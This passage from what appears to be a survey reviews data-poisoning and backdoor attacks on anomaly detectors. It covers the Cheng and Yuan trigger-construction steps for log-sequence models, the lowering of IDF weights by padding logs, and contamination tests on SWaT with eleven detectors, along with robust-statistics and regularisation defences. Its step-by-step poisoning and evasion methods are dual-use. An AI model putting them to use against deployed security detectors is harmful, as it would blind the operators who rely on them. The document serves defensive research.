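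Nkashama, Félicien and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning for Network Anomaly Detection under Data Contamination*, propose a defence that changes what the autoencoder minimises:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z − c‖²

The second term pulls the code z of every training example toward a centre c, which the network also learns, and λ sets the strength of the pull. Normal data then forms a dense group of codes, and the network is less able to encode a few attacks in a separate region. They report clearly better results on contaminated data than with standard autoencoders. As in the earlier study, they added real, unaltered attack traffic, so they did not test poison designed to move the centre.

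### Backdoors in one-class sequence detectors

A backdoor hides any attack that carries a planted pattern, called the trigger, whereas the poisoning methods described so far hide one target or one type of attack. In *Backdoor Attack against One-Class Sequential Anomaly Detection Models*, Cheng and Yuan (2024) put backdoors in two neural detectors that read computer logs, Deep SVDD and OC4Seq.

Deep SVDD uses a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one entry at a time and turns it into a list of numbers. Training brings the lists for normal sequences close to a common centre, so Deep SVDD is a centroid detector that learns its own measurements. OC4Seq does this for both whole sequences and shorter pieces of them.

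The attacker needs no examples of attacks to create the backdoor. Cheng and Yuan worked with sequences of 40 log entries and proceeded as follows:

1. They picked 50 normal sequences and chose six positions in each as placeholders.
2. They made 200 variants of each sequence by filling the placeholders with random normal entries. The resulting 10,000 variants made up a tenth of the training data.
3. They trained the detector with two extra goals. One brought the average of the variants close to the normal centre, and the other kept each variant close to its original.

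The detector learns to ignore the entries in the six placeholder positions as long as the other 34 entries, which form the trigger, match. The attacker can later put up to six abnormal entries in the placeholders, and the result still lands near the centre.

Ordinary tests show little sign of the backdoor. On logs from the BlueGene/L supercomputer, Deep SVDD's F1 score was 0.939 without the backdoor and 0.952 with it. On logs from the Thunderbird supercomputer, it was 0.955 without and 0.956 with. The clearest sign of damage was in OC4Seq, whose recall on the Thunderbird logs fell from 0.83 to 0.71, but a user who had never seen a clean version of the model would have no earlier figure to compare this with.

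The backdoor matters most for attacks that require several abnormal entries. On the Thunderbird logs, Deep SVDD without the backdoor missed 99.9% of the test sequences with one abnormal entry, but only 14% of those with six. Cheng and Yuan report that the versions with the backdoor still missed a high proportion of the sequences with several abnormal entries.

However, their attacker is a dishonest company that trains the model for a customer. It controls the training goals as well as the data, so the attack also involves tampering with the learning algorithm. They varied the strength of each extra training goal separately but did not report a test with both switched off, so the experiments don't show whether someone who could only insert the 10,000 variants into a log would succeed.

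Backdoors made for ordinary classifiers don't transfer easily to anomaly detection. Taghavi and Mirzaei (2024), in *Backdooring Outlier Detection Methods*, studied image classifiers that also have to recognise when an input belongs to none of the known classes. Existing backdoors had little effect on this ability because they were designed to make a classifier confuse one known class with another. Taghavi and Mirzaei designed two kinds of trigger to attack it, one that makes outliers look familiar and one that makes familiar inputs look like outliers.

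### Detectors that treat logs as language

Some recent detectors convert log entries into text and compare their meaning. So far, few studies have tested how poisoning affects them. *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection* (2026) compares six detectors based on counts, sequences or meaning, but assumes that nobody has tampered with the logs and leaves poisoning to later work. It does note that if a detector takes its vocabulary and word weights from the same unlabelled logs that it scores, an attacker can alter the weights without changing any labels.

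These weights usually come from inverse document frequency (IDF), which makes rare words count more. A common version gives a word the weight ln(N/n), where N is the number of log sessions and n is the number that contain the word. A word that occurs in one of 10,000 sessions has a weight of 9.2. If an attacker adds 99 harmless sessions with the same word, its weight falls to 4.6, and a later attack containing that word stands out much less.

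*NLLog* (2026) describes a detector that represents each session by a weighted average of this kind. It reports that calculating the word weights once from a clean period and then freezing them reduces the harm from contaminated retraining data. Like a fixed filter around a centroid, frozen weights become outdated, in this case when the software starts producing new messages. Even with frozen weights, an attacker can pad a malicious session with ordinary entries until the average looks normal. *NLLog* found this evasion to be a greater practical threat than poisoning.

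## Eleven detectors compared on the same contaminated data

Most poisoning experiments use their own data, poison and measure of success, so it is hard to compare types of detector across them. Ozbek and colleagues trained eleven detectors on the same contaminated data from the SWaT water plant. They assumed an offline workflow in which engineers export old plant records, train a detector once and deploy it. Attack records can slip into the export through a missing label or a badly merged file, and an intruder on the historian can alter stored readings.

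### The detectors

The eleven include PCA, a one-class SVM, the local outlier factor (LOF), a nearest-neighbour detector (KNN) that uses the distance to the fifth-nearest training point, and two neural networks. One is an ordinary autoencoder. The other, an LSTM autoencoder, uses a recurrent network to reconstruct windows of 30 consecutive records. The remaining five work as follows:

- An isolation forest splits the data repeatedly, each time at a random value of a random sensor. Unusual records end up alone after only a few splits, so a short path counts as anomalous. The score is an average over 100 trees, each grown from just 256 records.
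- A histogram detector (HBOS) divides each sensor's range into ten bins and counts the training records in each. It adds up how rare each reading is by itself and ignores unusual combinations.
- A robust covariance detector (MCD, for minimum covariance determinant) calculates the mean and spread from the most tightly packed part of the training data. It then measures a record's distance from that mean in units of the spread.
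- A cluster-based detector (CBLOF) sorts the training data into eight clusters and scores a record by its distance from the nearest large one.
- An angle-based detector (ABOD) compares the directions from a record to its ten nearest training points. These directions vary widely for a record in the middle of the data and very little for one far outside.

PCA, the isolation forest, HBOS, CBLOF and the ordinary autoencoder trained on all the normal training records. The SVM, LOF, KNN, ABOD and MCD would have been too slow or needed too much memory on the full set, so they trained on 50,000 of those records, chosen at random. Even so, KNN took 264 seconds to train, compared with 1.5 seconds for PCA.

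### Three kinds of contamination

The cleaned dataset held 395,298 normal records and 54,621 attack records. For every detector except the LSTM autoencoder, Ozbek's group put a random 70% of the records into the training part, about 276,700 normal ones and 38,200 from attacks. On clean data the detectors saw only the normal records. For the contaminated runs, the group tried three methods:

- Random injection adds randomly chosen attack records from the training part and treats them as normal.
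- Similarity-targeted injection adds the attack records closest to the mean of the clean training data.
- Feature noise leaves out attack records altogether and adds small random errors to some of the normal ones.

The amounts of contamination were 1%, 3%, 5% and 10% of the clean training set, or about 2,770 to 27,700 records. The group repeated every test with three random seeds.

Feature noise did hardly any damage, which is unsurprising because the noise was small. The typical error was 15% of a sensor's normal standard deviation, and errors of that size in a tenth of the records raise the sensor's variance by only about 0.2%.

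The largest losses came from injected attack records. The table gives each detector's results on clean data and its largest average loss in any of the twelve contaminated conditions. The last column is the clean score minus that loss.

| Detector | Clean F1 | Clean false-negative rate | Worst F1 loss | Lowest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | 0.881 | 0.203 | 0.442 | 0.44 |
| LOF | 0.876 | 0.137 | 0.660 | 0.22 |
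| ABOD | 0.874 | 0.201 | 0.674 | 0.20 |
| Autoencoder | 0.867 | 0.203 | 0.302 | 0.57 |
| KNN | 0.848 | 0.226 | 0.648 | 0.20 |
| One-class SVM | 0.814 | 0.292 | 0.068 | 0.75 |
| PCA | 0.813 | 0.308 | 0.045 | 0.77 |
| HBOS | 0.771 | 0.343 | 0.007 | 0.76 |
| CBLOF | 0.754 | 0.387 | 0.182 | 0.57 |
| Isolation forest | 0.733 | 0.416 | 0.000 | 0.73 |
| MCD | 0.726 | 0.321 | 0.126 | 0.60 |

The five detectors that scored highest on clean data also lost the most. Four of them fell sharply at just 1% random injection. LOF dropped from 0.876 to about 0.398, KNN from 0.848 to 0.335, ABOD from 0.874 to 0.305 and the LSTM autoencoder from 0.881 to 0.440. The fifth, the ordinary autoencoder, declined gradually and reached its lowest score at 10%.

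LOF, KNN and ABOD all score a record using a handful of training points, so a few similar attack records in the training data can make an attack look normal. At their worst, they did about as badly as a detector that flags every record, which would have an F1 score of 0.217 because about 12% of the test records were attacks. LOF's lowest score was almost exactly that, and the other two did slightly worse.

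The isolation forest's performance did not drop with contamination, but it missed 42% of attacks even when its training data was clean, three times as many as LOF. Its F1 score and false-negative rate imply that about 98% of its alarms were correct, so it probably catches only the most conspicuous attacks. Its small trees may also protect it from contamination. At the highest contamination level, a tree of 256 records contains about 23 attack records on average, and these come from many different attacks.

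MCD is designed to withstand outliers but lost almost three times as much performance as ordinary PCA. PCA's good result applies only to this kind of contamination, since attackers who tailored their traffic to PCA on the Abilene network made it miss many more attacks.

### Similar records and random ones

Similarity-targeted injection was usually less harmful than random injection at low levels, but it badly damaged LOF, KNN and ABOD at 10%. The size of the attack pool may explain this. At 1%, the method picks the 7% of attack records in the pool that lie closest to the mean. These probably come from only a few attacks, so the detector can still recognise the rest. At 10%, both methods use 72% of the pool, so they add mostly the same records.

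An attacker might do better at low contamination levels by choosing records near one target, but Ozbek and colleagues didn't try this. They describe their selection as a rule of thumb and caution that random records are not necessarily worse than a well-designed attack.

### Thresholds chosen with labelled attacks

After each contaminated training run, Ozbek's group set a new threshold on a clean validation set. For all but the LSTM autoencoder, that set held about 67,500 records, including 8,200 labelled attacks, and the group chose the threshold with the best F1 score. Resetting the threshold isolates the damage to the model itself. For example, if contamination lowers every score by the same amount, a new threshold repairs the detector completely.

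As with the 2022 tests of neural detectors on network traffic, few operators would have the labelled attacks needed to do this. Those who did could also use them to search the training data for similar records.

The one-class SVM shows how much the labels can help. Its outlier fraction was 0.01, as in Biggio's kernel-width tests, so its own boundary could reject at most about 1% of the training set. At the highest level of contamination, attack records made up 9.1% of that set, so the boundary must have accepted at least 89% of them. The SVM scored at least 0.75 only because the labelled data allowed a stricter threshold.

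### Near-identical records in training and test data

The random split may make the local detectors look more fragile than they are. SWaT has one record per second, and its attacks lasted 22 minutes on average if there were 41 of them, or 25 minutes if there were 36. A random split therefore puts some seconds of an attack in the training data and others in the test data. Ozbek and colleagues list this among their limitations but do not discuss how it affects contamination, so what follows is an inference from their description.

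At 1% random injection, the 50,000 records that KNN trained on would include about 495 from attacks, assuming the group drew this sample after adding the contamination. An average attack would contribute 12 to 14 records, or one for every 110 seconds of its duration. KNN accepts a record as normal if it has five close neighbours. A water plant changes slowly, so a test record from the middle of an attack could easily have five near-copies in the training data. If so, the experiment mainly measures whether a detector still recognises an attack after learning part of the same attack as normal.

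This is a realistic test if an attacker plans to repeat an attack already in the archive, but it is much weaker evidence about how detectors handle new attacks. To measure how well a contaminated detector catches those, an experimenter would have to keep whole attacks out of the injected data and test only on them.

The split probably also inflates the scores of local detectors on clean data. The 50,000 training records amount to about one for every eight seconds of normal operation, so a normal test record almost always has a close match and rarely causes a false alarm. LOF, KNN and ABOD may therefore have started with scores that were too high, exaggerating their fall under contamination. The effect on PCA or HBOS should be much smaller, because no single training record influences them much.

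The origin of the normal records is also unclear. Ozbek's group describes the data as pooled from SWaT's normal and attack files, but *SRLR* (2025), a paper on attacks against plant controllers, reports the same 449,919 records, 12.14% of them attacks, for the attack-period file alone. If the group's records all came from that file, the "normal" data was recorded between attacks and may include periods when the plant was still recovering from one.

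### Why the LSTM autoencoder is hard to compare

The LSTM autoencoder needs consecutive records, so Ozbek's group tested it differently. They trained it on the start of the normal-operation file, set its threshold using the first half of the attack period, and tested it on the second half. A window of 30 records counted as an attack if any record in it did, so a missed attack doesn't mean the same thing for this detector as for the others.

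Its contamination may also have been unrealistic. The group drew single attack records at random from the same pool as for the other detectors and appended them to the normal sequence before cutting it into windows. Random selection leaves gaps in time, so these windows would have joined records that were not consecutive in the plant. The pool also covered the whole attack period, so some injected records could reappear in the second half, where the detector was tested.

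It is also odd that the LSTM autoencoder had already lost 0.441 at 1% random injection and lost only 0.442 in its worst condition, so adding up to ten times as many attack records made almost no difference. Other tests on time series found a steadier decline. Because experimenters can't simply insert single anomalies into continuous data, *Calibrated One-class Classification for Unsupervised Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2022) treated short sequences as units and removed different numbers of anomalous ones from two training sets. All the detectors it tested got worse as contamination increased. *IMPACT* (2026) reports that every method it compared got progressively worse between 2% and 10% contamination, except its own, which looks for contaminated samples and relabels them as anomalies. Most of those methods also learn from some known anomalies, so they are not directly comparable with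 a detector trained only on normal data.

Tuning gave both neural detectors an advantage. The group tried 426 versions of the ordinary autoencoder and 216 of the LSTM autoencoder, then chose among the best partly by how well they performed under 10% similarity-targeted injection. It tuned PCA and the SVM less extensively and left the others at or near their default settings. The neural detectors still lost far more performance than PCA, so the uneven tuning makes PCA's lead more convincing. The rankings of LOF, KNN and the other untuned detectors are less certain.

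### Other comparisons under contamination

Donné, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Anomaly Detection Under Contaminated Data*, compared an autoencoder, a one-class SVM and an isolation forest on two industrial datasets. One describes faults in Scania trucks, and the other, SMD, contains measurements from 28 server machines. They raised the level of contamination by removing normal records from the training data while keeping the anomalies. Their measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance at all thresholds and so doesn't depend on choosing one. The table shows how much it changed relative to the least contaminated training set, which already contained 1.7% anomalies for Scania and 4.5% for SMD:

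| Dataset and contamination | Autoencoder | One-class SVM | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scania, 6.35% | −21.0% | −12.4% | −0.8% |
| Scania, 14.5% | −28.6% | −34.6% | −2.5% |
| Scania, 45.9% | −55.4% | −69.1% | −14.3% |
| SMD, 8.3% | −16.0% | −8.6% | −6.2% |
| SMD, 14.8% | −23.5% | −21.1% | −14.9% |
| SMD, 49.5% | −29.3% | −48.1% | −38.8% |

Below 10% contamination, the three detectors rank in the same order as on SWaT, where the autoencoder lost up to 35% of its F1 score, the SVM 8% and the isolation forest nothing. With more contamination, the SVM became the worst of the three, and on SMD even the isolation forest eventually lost more than the autoencoder. Ozbek's finding that the SVM and the isolation forest are stable may therefore not hold far beyond the 10% contamination tested.

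Part of these losses may come from having fewer normal records to train on. Donné and colleagues had to discard about 98% of the normal training records to reach 45.9% contamination on Scania. They also had no uncontaminated baseline, so their results can't show whether the first 1% of contamination does as much damage as it did to the local detectors on SWaT.

The autoencoder tended to lose more performance on SMD machines whose anomalies were spread out than on those whose anomalies formed a tight cluster. The correlation was only moderate (0.40), but it suggests that two training sets with the same percentage of contamination can harm a detector by quite different amounts.

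Results for images support the finding that neighbour methods lose much of their accuracy early. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) replaced 4%, 8% or 16% of the normal training images with defective ones. At 4%, the score of PatchCore, a nearest-neighbour method, for locating defects fell from 91.4 to 81.9 out of 100. At 16%, it was 79.7. RD, a neural method, fell from 92.9 to 91.5 at 4% and then recovered slightly. PatchCore's score for deciding whether an image contained any defect fell by only 1.9 points at 4%. These losses are far smaller than those of LOF and KNN on SWaT. Part of the reason may be that separate photographs are less alike than successive seconds of one attack, but the measures and the detectors also differ.

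In their 2024 tests on network traffic, Nkashama and colleagues compared only neural detectors. The plain autoencoder's score again declined gradually, but by more than on SWaT. On the CSE-CIC-IDS2018 dataset, its F1 score fell from 0.602 to 0.422 with 5% contamination and to 0.234 with 12%. The score of the version that pulls the codes of training examples toward a learned centre fell from 0.630 to 0.420. The group's results for DUAD, the autoencoder that filters its own training data, differ between its two studies. In 2022, 12% contamination hardly affected DUAD's score on NSL-KDD, but in 2024 the score fell from 0.926 to 0.787.

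*ADBench* (2022) is the broadest comparison, with 14 detectors that learn without labels and 57 datasets. When anomalies were repeated up to six times in both the training and the test data, almost all of these detectors did much worse. The median loss was 16% of the area under the ROC curve, which measures how reliably anomalies score higher than normal points. Six copies of every anomaly turn a dataset with 5% anomalies into one with 24%, well beyond the levels that Ozbek's group tried. This may explain why the results seem to contradict the stability of PCA, HBOS and the isolation forest on SWaT. The best detector also depended on the kind of anomaly. LOF did best on anomalies close to normal data, and KNN on those far from it.

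*On Diffusion Modeling for Anomaly Detection* (2023) used the same 57 datasets to compare detectors trained only on normal data with detectors trained on all the data, including anomalies. KNN was among the best on clean data. For contaminated data, the researchers raised the number of neighbours from 5 to 32, which makes it harder for a small group of anomalies to pass as normal. Ozbek and colleagues used the fifth neighbour throughout, so their results don't show how much of KNN's drop in performance a higher neighbour count would have prevented.

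## Whether simpler models resist poisoning better

On the contaminated SWaT data, PCA and the histogram detector lost little accuracy, while the neighbour methods and the LSTM autoencoder lost a great deal. It is tempting to conclude that simple detectors are safer, but "simple" can mean at least four things:

- The model has few parameters (numbers that training has to set).
- Training is strongly regularised, which means that a penalty or a cap keeps the model from fitting individual points closely.
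- The score depends on statistics of the whole training set, such as a mean or a histogram.
- The rule is simple enough for someone to calculate what poison can do to it.

A detector can be simple in one sense but not in another. PCA has few parameters and uses statistics of the whole dataset, but its training doesn't limit how much an extreme record can affect the model. A one-class SVM with a wide kernel is strongly regularised but may store hundreds of training points.

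### How far one point can move an estimate

Statisticians measure the effect of a single point with the influence function. Give a point at x a tiny weight ε, leave the weight 1 − ε to the rest of the data, and divide the resulting change in the estimate by ε. For a mean μ, the influence is

x − μ

which grows without limit as x moves away. For a median, the influence of any point above it is

1 / (2f)

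where f is the density of the data at the median. The formula doesn't contain x, so a point a million units away moves the median no more than a point just above it.

The breakdown point measures what many bad points can do together. Here are three estimates for five numbers as an attacker replaces more of them with 1,000. The trimmed mean drops the lowest and highest values and averages the rest.

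| Data | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 4, 5, 6, 7, 1,000 | 204.4 | 6 | 6 |
| 4, 5, 6, 1,000, 1,000 | 403 | 337 | 6 |
| 4, 5, 1,000, 1,000, 1,000 | 601.8 | 668.3 | 1,000 |

The median withstands two bad values out of five, or 500 out of 1,001, so its breakdown point is about one half. The mean's breakdown point is zero, because even one bad value among a million can shift the mean by any amount if it is extreme enough.

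Having few parameters does not in itself limit how much one poisoned point can change a model. The mean and the median are both single numbers, but the mean is one of the easiest estimates to shift unless something bounds or filters the inputs. If a sensor can only report values from 0 to 10, replacing one record in 1,000 moves the mean by at most 0.01. The filter in Kloft and Laskov's centroid detector also limits how far one point can move the centroid.

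Only some forms of regularisation limit how far a single point can move an estimate. Suppose training pulls the estimate toward zero by dividing the sum of the data by n + λ instead of n. With λ = 5, the five clean numbers give 3 instead of their mean, 6, and the set with one value of 1,000 gives 102.2. This halves each point's influence, but a more extreme value can still move the estimate any distance, and the estimate from clean data is now wrong too. Capping each point's weight, as a one-class SVM with a Gaussian kernel does, works better.

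Statistics computed over the whole dataset offer protection if each point can have only a limited effect on them. In a histogram, a record adds only one to the count of one bin per sensor. But a single record can still do harm if the detector sets the range of the bins from the lowest and highest training values. Suppose a sensor normally reads between 0 and 10, and ten bins cover that range. One training record of 1,000 makes every bin 100 units wide, so a reading of 90 falls into the same bin as normal data. Fixing the range in advance prevents this.

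A single training point can also affect many counts at once. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, which scores an email by how often each of its words has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail. One poisoned email can contain thousands of ordinary words, which makes the filter treat them all as signs of spam. By controlling 1% of the training messages, the researchers made the filter useless.

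Being easy to analyse doesn't limit the influence of a point either, but it lets the operator find out what the limit is.

### What medians and trimming gain and lose

Replacing a mean with a median helps most when the detector trains on unfiltered data. Suppose normal data follows a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker puts all the poison at one distance on the same side. By calculation, the centre moves this far, in standard deviations:

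| Attacker's share | Mean, poison at 3 | Mean, poison at 100 | 20% trimmed from each end, poison at 3 | 20% trimmed from each end, poison at 100 | Median, poison at 3 or 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.30 | 10 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 20% | 0.60 | 20 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| 40% | 1.20 | 40 | 1.36 | 33.7 | 0.97 |

When the poisoned points are placed at 100, the difference is very large until the attacker's share of the data exceeds the trimmed fraction. If a filter already removes everything beyond 3, using a median reduces the attacker's progress by only about half when the attacker's share is 10%, and by less when the share is higher.

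Poison close to the centre can shift a median more than a mean. If 10% of the data is poison placed one standard deviation from the centre, the mean moves by 0.10 standard deviations and the median by 0.14. The median moves further because it depends on how many points lie on each side of it, not on how far away they are.

Medians also need more clean data. If the data follow a bell curve, a median needs about 57% more points than a mean to be equally accurate. Trimming can discard legitimate behaviour. If a plant spends 20% of its time in a cleaning mode that produces its highest readings, a 20% trim removes all of those readings, and the detector may then raise an alarm at every cleaning.

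The measured results are mixed. The median-based Antidote resisted poisoning better than ordinary PCA, but MCD, which works much like trimming, lost more accuracy than PCA on SWaT.

### Regularisation in classifiers

To isolate the effect of complexity, an experimenter has to vary it while keeping the algorithm the same. The most careful tests of this kind use classifiers, which learn from labelled examples of two or more classes. Cinà writes in the thesis *Vulnerability of Machine Learning* that there has been relatively little research on poisoning models trained without labels, and that most attacks on clustering assume an attacker who knows the data and the algorithm perfectly.

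Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, trained weakly and strongly regularised versions of a linear SVM, an SVM with a Gaussian kernel, logistic regression and ridge classification. One task was to tell handwritten eights from nines, with up to 125 poisoned images added to 500 training images, so that poison made up at most 20% of the enlarged set. The other was to recognise one person's face among six. The attacker knew each model completely and computed the poisoned images to raise that model's error across all test images.

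The weakly regularised versions generally made more errors under attack. With 5% poison, the difference was statistically significant for all four algorithms on the digits and for all but logistic regression (p = 0.10) on the faces.

Strong regularisation limits how much any one poisoned point can affect an SVM. The regularisation setting C caps the weight of each training point, and the effect of moving a poisoned point is proportional to its weight. The linear SVM had a C of 100 in the weakly regularised version and 0.01 in the strongly regularised one. The attacker also had to change the digit images much more to harm the strongly regularised SVMs. Some of these poisoned images were visibly distorted, while nearly unaltered ones were enough to harm the weakly regularised SVMs.

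However, Demontis and colleagues warn against comparing the complexity of different algorithms. They found that nonlinear models tended to resist poisoning better than linear ones, and that random forests were quite robust. Neural networks also held up well against poison computed for strongly regularised linear models. This may be partly because nobody had designed the poison for these two types of model. The gradient method doesn't work on random forests, and the group considered efficient gradient-based poisoning of neural networks an open problem.

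They attribute this to forests and neural networks having enough capacity to fit a few odd images without changing how they classify the others. That capacity protects a model from an attacker who wants to ruin its overall accuracy, but it helps one who wants to hide a single target. The model stores the target's copies as a separate exception, as an HMM with spare states does. A result about overall accuracy can therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about most attacks on anomaly detectors.

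### How fast a model learns a backdoor

In *Backdoor Learning Curves*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2021) tested backdoors, which aim to leave ordinary accuracy intact. They added a trigger, such as a small patch of pixels, to 10% of the training images and gave these images the wrong label. They then raised the weight β of the poisoned images in training from 0 to 1 and measured the error, relative to the attacker's label, on test images with the trigger. The faster this error falls, the more easily the model learns the backdoor.

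The slope at β = 0 extends the influence function to a whole classifier:

slope = −(gradient of the test error) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the error on the poison)

Both gradients are with respect to the model's parameters. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training objective, including the regularisation penalty. A stronger penalty makes H larger, so the same poison moves the parameters less. In the example with five numbers, n + λ corresponds to H.

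Strongly regularised classifiers learned the backdoors slowly, and with some settings they stayed accurate on clean images while the backdoor mostly failed. (One sentence in the paper places these settings among the weakly regularised linear classifiers, which contradicts its general conclusion and may be a mistake.) For SVMs with a Gaussian kernel, a wider kernel also helped, as it did in the 2014 test of a one-class SVM on network packets. Fewer settings were safe when the trigger was larger or more visible.

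Cinà and colleagues also identified the seven training images that most influenced the classification of a test image. Many of these images carried the trigger when the model was weakly regularised, but not when it was strongly regularised.

For neural networks, the group varied size and training time instead of the penalty. The networks had 18 or 50 layers, and they sorted photographs into ten classes:

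| Network | Passes through the data | Clean accuracy, 5% poison | Backdoor success, 5% poison | Backdoor success, 15% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 layers | 10 | 95.9% | 41.6% | 88.0% |
| 18 layers | 50 | 97.4% | 52.6% | 88.9% |
| 50 layers | 10 | 97.8% | 72.0% | 94.4% |
| 50 layers | 50 | 98.8% | 80.7% | 95.1% |

At 5% poison, the smaller network with less training learned the backdoor about half as well as the larger one with more training, but its clean accuracy was three percentage points lower. At 15% poison, most of its advantage in resisting the backdoor was gone.

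These results may not carry over to anomaly detectors. In a classifier, a poisoned image's label conflicts with the labels of many similar, correctly labelled images, and strong regularisation favours the majority. An anomaly detector treats all its training data as normal, so there are no conflicting labels to counteract the poison. Regularisation helps only if it keeps the accepted region close to the bulk of the data. If it only loosens the region, the detector may accept the attacker's target input even without poisoning.

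### Forests, trees and a common defence

A random forest is more complicated than a single decision tree, but it resists poisoning better. Paracha, Arshad and colleagues, in *Deep Behavioral Analysis of Machine Learning Algorithms Against Data Poisoning*, flipped the labels of randomly chosen records in four network-security datasets. Flipping 15% of the labels in one of them, UNSW-NB15, reduced a decision tree's accuracy by 15.0% and a random forest's by 8.5%. Across all the tests, the random forest was the most resilient of six algorithms. One of the others was naive Bayes, a simple model that estimates only a mean and a variance for each feature in each class.

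Paracha and colleagues also list one accuracy under poisoning for each algorithm. The forest has the highest, at 77.0%, and naive Bayes the lowest, at 47.5%. The list doesn't include accuracies without poisoning, so naive Bayes may have been less accurate to begin with.

*A Behaviour-Informed Approach to Mitigate Data Poisoning Attacks for Machine Learning* (Paracha, 2025), the thesis that followed, applied one defence, SecureLearn, to several algorithms. SecureLearn cleans the training data, then also trains the model on deliberately altered examples. Against three kinds of poisoning, neural networks kept a recall of at least 97%. With 20% poison aimed at outliers, the forest's recall was at least 84%. The lowest recall was 78% for decision trees and 57% for naive Bayes on handwritten digits. Naive Bayes classifies digits poorly even when the data is clean, so its low recall may have little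 to do with poison. Still, these tests give no sign that a model with fewer parameters is easier to protect.

### Training many copies on resampled data

Part of a random forest's advantage comes from bagging, which trains many copies of a model on random resamples of the training data and combines their outputs. A resample is usually as large as the original set but can include the same point more than once, so any given point is missing from about 37% of the resamples.

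In *Bagging classifiers for fighting poisoning attacks in adversarial classification tasks* (2011), Biggio, Corona and colleagues argued that bagging should weaken poisoning because poisoned points are a kind of outlier and bagging reduces the influence of outliers. They tested this on a widely used spam filter and a web intrusion detector. The detector was probably HMM-Web, which the paper cites and which two of the researchers had helped to build. They called their results preliminary but considered bagging a very promising defence.

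How much bagging helps depends on the model and on how the detectors trained on different resamples are combined. Bagging does not protect a mean, because the average of the means of many resamples approaches the mean of the original data, including the poison. Plain bagging with a majority vote also fails for a detector that uses the nearest training point. A single poisoned point placed close to the target appears in about 63% of the resamples, so most of the detectors accept the target.

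Earlier research found that bagging reduces the influence of outliers more if it draws the most outlying points less often. If it draws them at a fifth of the usual rate, one near-copy of the target appears in 18% of the resamples, and the attacker needs four near-copies to win the vote. If each detector instead trains on a random 1% of the data, the attacker needs 69. The isolation forest's small samples probably help it in the same way. Drawing outliers less often would do little against an attacker who poisons the data gradually, because the poisoned points are not outliers when they arrive.

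### The arguments for and against simple detectors

The case for simpler models is strongest when the detector can't store individual exceptions, because the poison then has to outweigh the normal data. An attack on a centroid detector with a sliding window therefore needs more poisoned points as the window grows, whereas a handful of near-copies of the target can defeat a nearest-neighbour detector of any size. With a detector that can't store exceptions, the operator can also calculate in advance what share of the data an attacker would need to control, and compare it with the share that any one source supplies.

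But a detector too simple to learn exceptions can't learn rare, legitimate tasks either, and it tends to miss subtle attacks. On clean SWaT data, PCA missed more than twice as many attack records as LOF. Even if PCA's F1 score always fell as much as in its worst test, its average would be higher than LOF's once the chance of 1% random contamination exceeded about one in seven. An operator who is confident that the training data is clean would therefore do better with LOF on these figures, though they probably overstate LOF's performance because the data was split randomly.

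A simple rule also makes it easier to design an attack. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* noted in 2012 that researchers had so far poisoned only simple anomaly detectors. F-Secure's *Poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment* says the three attacks on the company's program-launch model also work on essentially any model that compares statistical distributions with thresholds and keeps learning from many computers. F-Secure calls such models easy to understand.

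This openness makes the security of simple detectors easier to judge. When the best possible attack on a detector is known, later research is unlikely to lower its measured resistance. A complex detector may look robust only because nobody has found a good attack yet. For example, the autoencoders that resisted full-size attacks on SWaT in 2020 accepted seven of them as normal a year later, after the same research group had changed the attacks and the training.
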